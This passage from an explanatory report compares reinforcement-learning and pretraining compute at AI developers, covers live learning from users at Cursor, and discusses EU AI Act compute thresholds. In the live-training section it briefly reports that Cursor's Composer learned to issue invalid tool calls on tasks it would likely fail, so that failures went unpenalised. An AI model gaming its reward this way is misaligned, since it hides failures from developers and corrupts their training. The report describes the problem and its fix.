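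Other developers took longer. Patel and AJ wrote in June 2025 that AI labs were generally spending little on RL compared with pretraining. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that all post-training for V3.2 came to more than 10% of pretraining cost. In February 2026, Cursor claimed that its post-training had exceeded the pretraining cost of its base model, which it hadn't pretrained itself. So the forecast's timing was about right for the companies that scaled RL the most, partly because it used an overestimate of R1's RL compute in place of the larger but unknown RL compute of closed developers.

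Nobody outside the companies can test the other half of the forecast, that growth would then slow to about fourfold a year. Testing it would require at least two absolute figures for RL compute from the same developer after it reached parity, and no developer has published them.

### GPT-5 and the smaller denominator

RL's share can also rise because pretraining shrinks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this happened at OpenAI. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and still get the same performance.

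In its round-number illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would produce an equally good model. The total falls about ninefold, and post-training rises from 1% of pretraining to 10% even though spending on it doesn't change.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or train a small model with RL until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. RL on a large new model needs many experiments and a lot of carefully designed training data, and OpenAI was short of time because competitors, especially Anthropic, were ahead in coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You adds that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model,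 and saw this as a disaster.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers chips and AI, gives a somewhat different account, in which o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o as their base model. The share would then have risen only because post-training compute grew, while pretraining compute stayed the same. Epoch AI estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 was built on GPT-4o and used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, a crude upper bound on its post-training compute is 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 68% of its pretraining compute.

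The bound is weak because Epoch AI inferred such figures partly from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If GPT-4.5 took twice the estimated compute, the bound would rise to about 240%.

Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute again, because tripling post-training would soon take nearly as much compute as tripling the whole training budget. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run, which fits that forecast.

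### What Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate implies

Epoch AI's headline figures for Grok 4 cover pretraining and RL together, so an RL share needs a further assumption. Three are worth comparing.

| Assumption | RL relative to pretraining, in FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Equal FLOP in both stages | 100% |
| Equal GPU-hours, with 25% utilisation in pretraining and 3–10% in RL | 12–40% |
| The same pretraining as Grok 3, and RL for the rest | about 9% |

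An equal split of FLOP between RL and pretraining is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 246 million H100-hours. RL's half of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need all of those hours at about 29% utilisation, which is far above the usual range for RL, and would leave no time for pretraining.

The 9% comes from subtracting Epoch AI's figure of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 from its 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. Both figures are uncertain, and rounding in the Grok 4 figure alone means the result could be anywhere from zero to 20%.

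Epoch AI's two totals for Grok 4 are also hard to reconcile. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million H100-hours would take 57% of the chips' 16-bit peak, but Epoch AI gives 30–40% as typical of large-scale training. Training in 8-bit arithmetic or different assumptions behind the two totals could explain the discrepancy. Either way, the FLOP total doesn't seem to account for the low utilisation of a large RL stage. The 12–40% range is the most defensible of the three, though it is as vague as the xAI statements it is based on.

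### No public estimate for the closed models of 2026

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published estimate of the RL share for any closed frontier model released this year, including GPT-6 Astra and the current Claude and Gemini models. Part of the reason is technical. Epoch AI often infers a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores, but it doesn't do this for reasoning models, because the compute they use while answering also improves their scores. Its 2025 list of large models therefore has no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if the method worked for reasoning models, it would estimate only their total training compute, not the RL share.

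*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post from Digital Applied, makes the general claim that post-training compute now exceeds pretraining compute at frontier labs. The only relevant disclosure it cites is Cursor's, about Composer 1.5. It also cites DeepSeek-R1, but that model's RL took less than 1% of its pretraining FLOP.

### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

Developers' interest in raising RL's share further depends on how much additional RL improves their models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that it improves them much less than other uses of compute do. A developer can also improve a reasoning model's answers by letting it write more tokens before it answers, which uses more inference compute. Ord estimates that RL compute must increase about 10,000-fold to match the improvement from a 100-fold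 increase in inference compute.

He gets this from the slopes of OpenAI's charts. OpenAI launched o1 with two graphs of scores on the AIME mathematics competition, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and span about a factor of 100. Over that span, the score rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. OpenAI's later chart for o1 and o3 has a similar slope, rising from 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000.

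If Ord is right, multiplying RL compute by k² improves scores about as much as multiplying inference compute by k, so ten times the RL compute should match about three times the inference compute. Ord checks this against charts of score by number of tokens. o3, which used ten times o1's RL compute, needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on two other benchmarks, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, so the GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the rule.

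He combines his rule with earlier estimates that 100 times more pretraining is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference. Together, they imply that the same increase in pretraining is equivalent to about a million times more RL. Each new GPT generation, up to GPT-4, used about 100 times more pretraining than the one before.

Scaling RL was still worthwhile at first because RL used so little compute to begin with. In Ord's example, o3's tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute. Once RL and pretraining compute are equal, as in the table near the start of this section, the next tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to parity but had not reached it, and that one or two more jumps were possible before scaling RL required a large increase in total compute.

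### Objections to Ord

The slopes come from one company and mostly from one benchmark, on which scores cannot exceed 100%. They are also specific to particular recipes. Khatri and colleagues found that changing a recipe can raise the level at which an RL run plateaus, and OpenAI may have improved its recipe since o3. But the longest run by Khatri and colleagues gained little in the second half of its GPU-hours, so extending a fixed recipe can yield even less than Ord's rule predicts.

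According to Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. This appears to contradict Ord directly, since by his rules tripling RL is worth only as much as increasing pretraining by a factor of about 1.4. The two are probably measuring different things. Ord separates the effect of RL at a given number of tokens from the effect of the longer answers that RL makes possible, and he attributes most of the early gains to the longer answers. A developer trying to improve a product benefits from both effects, but pays for the longer answers every time someone uses the model.

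The recurring compute needed for inference is also a reason to keep scaling RL past parity with pretraining. Suppose a model's RL and pretraining each used an amount of compute P, and serving the model over its lifetime uses I. Scaling RL tenfold would add 9P, while tripling inference to get the same improvement would add 2I. RL would then use less compute if I is more than 4.5P, which is plausible for a very popular product. The next tenfold increase in RL would add 90P and save compute only if I were above 45P.

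A fitted law from July 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* models the result of training as a function of model size, pretraining tokens and RL compute, then estimates the best way to split a given compute budget. The best RL share rises with the total budget, while the best amount of pretraining data stays close to the Chinchilla rule, a standard guide to how many tokens a model of a given size should see. Models also improved faster during RL if they had seen more pretraining data, which suggests that a developer can't keep raising the RL share by neglecting pretraining. The estimated best splits are extrapolations to models that nobody has trained, and the approach sometimes failed when strong models were already close to the maximum score on an easy benchmark. The paper is still better evidence on the optimal share than a comparison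 of slopes, because it varies pretraining and RL together.

### How far the share can still rise

Suppose a developer's total training compute grows fivefold a year, pretraining stays fixed, and RL gets everything else.

| | RL relative to pretraining | Share of the total | Growth of RL in that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10% | 9% | |
| After one year | 450% | 82% | 45-fold |
| After two years | 2,650% | 96% | 5.9-fold |

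Within two years, RL compute is growing almost as slowly as total training compute, as Epoch AI argues it must. RL's share nears 100% only because this developer never pretrains a larger model. If pretraining compute also grew fivefold a year, RL compute could keep growing at that rate indefinitely while its share stayed constant. By Ord's rule, each fivefold increase in RL compute would help as much as a 2.2-fold increase in inference compute, so RL would keep improving models, but much more slowly than in 2025.

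### The estimates compared

All percentages are relative to pretraining.

| Model | RL share | Unit | What counts as RL | Basis | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, March 2022 | 1.6% | FLOP | RL stage, including mixed-in pretraining text | Developer's figures | High |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | 0.3–0.7% | FLOP | One RL run | Disclosed settings, estimated length | Fairly high |
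| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | 3.8% | GPU-hours | One RL run | Developer's figures | High |
| MiniMax-M1, June 2025 | 0.4–4.4% of continued pretraining | FLOP | One RL run | GPU-hours, assumed utilisation | Medium |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about 100% | GPU-hours | RL stage | Launch slide without units | Low to medium |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 12–40% | FLOP | RL stage | The row above, assumed utilisation | Low |
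| GPT-5, August 2025 | at most about 70% | FLOP | All post-training | Estimates for two other models | Very low |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | above 10% | Cost | All post-training | Developer's statement | Medium |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | above 100% | Not stated | All post-training | Developer's statement | Medium |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | up to about 570% | Not stated | Cursor's own training, including continued pretraining | Developer's chart | Low for RL alone |

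Much of the spread would remain even if every developer reported accurately. The two rows for R1-Zero differ mainly in their unit, as do the two for Grok 4. The rows for all post-training include fine-tuning and, for DeepSeek, perhaps the training of specialist models. Some RL compute may also go uncounted. Patel and AJ report that at least one lab generates training data on inference clusters that would otherwise be underused, and a count of the training cluster's GPU-hours would miss that compute.

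The share depends just as much on the size of the base model. If Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as in the earlier example, the same amount of training on a model with Grok 3's estimated pretraining would make up only 7% of the total compute.

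## When a deployed model learns from its users: training or inference?

The counts so far treat training a model and using it as separate activities, but some companies now combine them. Software turns customers' reactions to the model's answers into rewards, and a trainer uses the rewards to update the parameters and redeploys the model. A token generated for a customer can therefore also be part of a rollout.

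When RL runs on a separate cluster, the policy generates tokens only for training. A deployed model's answers are useful to customers, so the company would have generated them even if the model didn't learn from them. Generation takes 2N FLOP per token in both cases, but it is not obvious that the deployed model's generation belongs in a count of training compute.

### Live learning at Cursor

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it on screen. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, puts its traffic at over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

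0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer bad ones.

The training method needs suggestions from the current version of the policy, so Cursor has to deploy each new version to get data for the next update. Deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests. Cursor doesn't disclose how many of those requests it trains on.

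*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Cursor's coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, derives rewards from the users' responses and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if it finds no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

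Live training supplements RL in simulated coding environments, which remains the main method for models like Composer. Live training avoids having to simulate the user, which is harder than simulating a computer. But its reward is noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

Live training can also change which examples are used to update the model. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Its Composer model learned to make such calls on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded examples brought no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by training on the broken calls as negative examples. A compute count that assumed a constant fraction of examples was used for training would have been wrong both before and after the fix.

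### Experiments with user feedback

Most other work on learning from users is still experimental. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system in which serving, judging and training run at the same time. A judge reads each answer together with the user's next message and votes on whether the answer was good. If the message contains a correction, the judge also writes a hint, and the model learns to answer as it would have with the hint in its prompt.

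The main test used a 4-billion-parameter model and simulated users with different preferences, such as a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Training began after every 16 samples. The model needed about 10 sessions on average to satisfy a user's preferences when it learned from all users together, and 15 when it learned from each separately. The loop therefore works on a small scale, but the simulated users had simple preferences, and real users may react much less consistently.

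Other experiments train models on stored conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compares how the model originally behaved with how it would have behaved if it had already seen the user's follow-up. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a follow-up may not be a reliable basis for a lasting change, so a system has to select what to learn. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developer redeploys the improved model to collect better data for the next round.

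| System | Status | Cycle | Data | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor Tab | In production | 1.5–2 hours | Over 400 million requests a day, share used unknown | Suggestion accepted or rejected |
| Composer | In production | About 5 hours | Billions of tokens per cycle | Users' responses to the agent's work |
| *OpenClaw-RL* | Experiment with simulated users | Every 16 samples | Tens of sessions or fewer | Next message, scored by a judge |
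| *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* | Experiment on stored conversations | No live cycle | WildChat | Follow-up message |
| *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* | Experiment | Repeated rounds | Interactions after deployment | Text from the environment |

### Three counting rules

Suppose a model with 30 billion active parameters writes 1 trillion tokens a day for its users, and the developer trains once on 1% of them. The size is realistic, since Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2.5 according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, has 32 billion active parameters. Training on 10 billion tokens a day means about 2 billion per five-hour cycle, which fits Cursor's "billions". Leaving out attention and the reading of prompts, three counting rules give these totals:

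| Rule | Calculation for one day | FLOP per day | FLOP per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updates only | 6N × 10 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 6.6 × 10²³ |
| Updates plus the writing of the tokens used | 8N × 10 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 8.8 × 10²³ |
| Updates plus all traffic | 6N × 10 billion + 2N × 1 trillion tokens | 6.2 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |

The highest total is 34 times the lowest. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 99% of tokens that the developer never trains on. The ratio is 1 + 1/(3f), where f is the fraction of traffic used for training. It would be about 4 if the developer trained on 10% of the traffic and more than 300 at 0.1%. The all-traffic total would change much less.

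A day of real traffic shows how large the serving term can be. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces figures DeepSeek published for 24 hours in February 2025. V3 and R1 generated 168 billion tokens that day from 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of which were already cached. Generating the output and processing the uncached input took about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the best guess for all of R1-Zero's RL. If DeepSeek had trained on even a tiny sample of that traffic, the all-traffic rule would have made the day's training compute look larger than R1-Zero's.

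### What the developer would have computed anyway

One way to choose between the rules is to ask how much compute the developer would have used without training. The model would still have served its customers, so the all-traffic rule greatly overstates the compute that training added. The rule that also counts generating the tokens used in training overstates it too, but by only 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day in the example. The rule that counts only updates comes closest.

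Besides updates, training can require a judge model that wouldn't otherwise run. A judge of the policy's size would add another 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day if it read each selected token once. If it had to read all trillion tokens to find the useful 1%, it would add 6 × 10²² FLOP a day, as much as serving the customers. A developer who relies on clicks, as Cursor can with Tab, avoids this extra compute. Wang and colleagues reduce it by separating the agent's main responses from auxiliary queries, which their system never trains on.

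Frequent updates also increase the compute needed for serving. Each deployment invalidates the key-value caches, so the model has to reread the history of any conversation that continues on the new version. On DeepSeek's day, caching saved about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. Five updates a day would lose only part of that saving, but the loss could still exceed the 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP used by the updates in the example.

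The test is also harder to apply if a company offers its model free or below cost in order to collect data. Some of the traffic then exists because of training, and only the company could estimate how much.

For a budget, the most useful count therefore includes the compute for updates, judges and any extra serving work. A comparison with ordinary RL should also include the compute used to generate the training tokens. Otherwise, a developer who replaced simulated tasks with live ones could report a quarter less compute for the same number of training tokens, even though the policy learned from just as many rollouts. The all-traffic total measures how much the model was used, so it is a poor measure of training for either purpose.

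One argument for the all-traffic rule is that the European Commission tells developers to count discarded synthetic data, because generating all the samples was necessary to obtain the selected ones. The same reasoning might apply to a developer who searches all its traffic for a few rare, informative failures. It doesn't apply to a random 1% sample, because the other 99% contributed nothing. Even in the search case, the company generated the answers to serve customers, whereas the Commission's rule concerns work intended to improve a model. Counting only the updates and the generation of the tokens used in them seems more sensible, but the guidelines don't address this case directly.

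### A training run without an end

A model that changes every five hours has up to 1,750 releases a year, each with a slightly longer history than the one before, and no single final run. Its compute figure therefore needs a date or a checkpoint, and ideally a daily rate. The total for a later checkpoint is the earlier checkpoint's total plus only the compute used since then, as with specialists that share an ancestor.

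The boundary between training and inference can be unclear even without live learning. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a checkpoint of a coding model that was released while its training run was still under way. The checkpoint used less training compute than the finished model, although both come from the same run.

The Commission's answer is fairly clear for the company that originally trained a model. The compute count starts with the large pretraining run, and everything the company does to the model afterwards, including after release, belongs to the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, likewise concludes that such training never creates a new model. The company must also keep monitoring its compute in case the model later crosses the EU's threshold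 of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose the model in the example entered service with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same amount used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It would cross the threshold after about five and a half months if only updates counted, after four months if generating the tokens used in them also counted, and after five days if all traffic counted. The choice of rule could therefore decide whether a model gains new legal obligations within its first week of service.

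A recital in the AI Act describes cumulative training compute as covering activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", so a company could argue that nothing after the first release counts. But each update improves a checkpoint before that checkpoint is deployed, and the instruction in the Commission's guidelines to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle would make little sense if the count stopped at release. The guidelines aren't binding, however, so a court could disagree.

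Different rules apply to a company that modifies someone else's model, as Cursor does with Kimi. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the example would pass that threshold after about three years of updates, or after about a month if all traffic counted. If each five-hour update counted as a separate modification, none would reach the threshold, since each takes only about 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A cumulative count seems closer to the rule's purpose. How updates are counted probably doesn't matter for Composer 2.5, because Cursor's other training would already exceed a third of the base model's compute if its published percentages refer to FLOP.

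### Updates for a single task

Some methods change a model's parameters while it works on one user's problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) defines test-time training as training on a learning problem that can differ for each test case. It contrasts this with a chatbot that developers fine-tune every hour but is the same for every user at any given moment.

The rewards come from several sources. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes TTRL, which samples many answers and rewards those that agree with the majority. This needs no answer key, but it can reinforce an error that most of the samples share. Alpha-RTL improves a chip design by running variants through engineering software and training on the results. This reward is more reliable, but running the software takes additional computation.

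*ReTTT* (2026) is one of the few papers to count the work per task. It trains an adapter, a small set of added parameters, on lessons that the model writes about its own attempts. With a 9-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, one version used about 525 training tokens and 7 gradient steps per episode, compared with 574 tokens and 13 steps for an earlier method. The success rate rose from 51.4% to 63.6%, but writing the lessons made the method use slightly more compute overall.

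The update in *ReTTT* is small. Training an adapter takes about 4N FLOP per token instead of 6N, because the trainer doesn't need gradients for the frozen parameters. For 525 tokens, that is about 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP, the same as generating 1,050 tokens. The true figure is higher because the trainer also has to process the text around those tokens.

By the earlier test, all of this is extra compute for training. But if the software discards the new parameters when the task ends, the developer has to repeat the work for every task. Economically, this resembles letting the model reason for longer, so counting it as inference makes sense, with the update reported on its own line. If the parameters stay in use for later tasks or other users, the same operations belong in the training total. A weakness of this approach is that a threshold based on training compute could miss a system that becomes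 much more capable during each task, just as such thresholds leave out long reasoning.

### Rollouts on hardware meant for customers

Serving and training can also share hardware without sharing tokens. Companies buy enough GPUs for peak demand, so many are underused at other times. Over one day in February 2025, DeepSeek's serving used a peak of 278 nodes, each with eight H800s, and an average of about 227. DeepSeek moves nodes to research and training at night. If all the nodes not needed for serving did this work, they would provide about 9,800 GPU-hours a day, enough to cover R1's 41,000 GPU-hours in just over four days.

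Gao, Zhao and colleagues (*ROSE*, 2026) went further and ran rollouts on GPUs that were still serving customers. When they replayed a day of production traffic on eight H800s, the chips averaged 18.9% compute utilisation. Their system keeps the serving and rollout models in memory and gives priority to customers when traffic rises. It raised training throughput by 1.3 to 3.3 times over systems with a fixed set of GPUs, while meeting customers' latency targets.

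These rollouts are easy to count in FLOPs because the policy generates them for training, so they count in full wherever they run. GPU-hours are harder to count because the company had already reserved the hardware for its customers. Counting only the training cluster's hours makes the run look more efficient than it was. Splitting the hours between training and serving customers would be fairer, but the result would then depend on how one values a GPU that would otherwise have been partly idle.

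How much capacity companies can borrow depends on how quickly they can return it. In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a week of traffic on 1,100 Nvidia H20s at Ant Group, most of which served models that received few requests. About 38% of the GPU-time could have gone to other work if a sleeping model took five seconds to wake, but only about 8% if it took four minutes. These are upper bounds that assume unlimited demand for the spare capacity, and the researchers haven't yet tested the RL part of their system end to end.

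Running rollouts on borrowed hardware can also add FLOP. When customers return, the system may have to move an unfinished rollout to another machine, where the policy has to reprocess all the tokens so far, as it does whenever its cache is lost.
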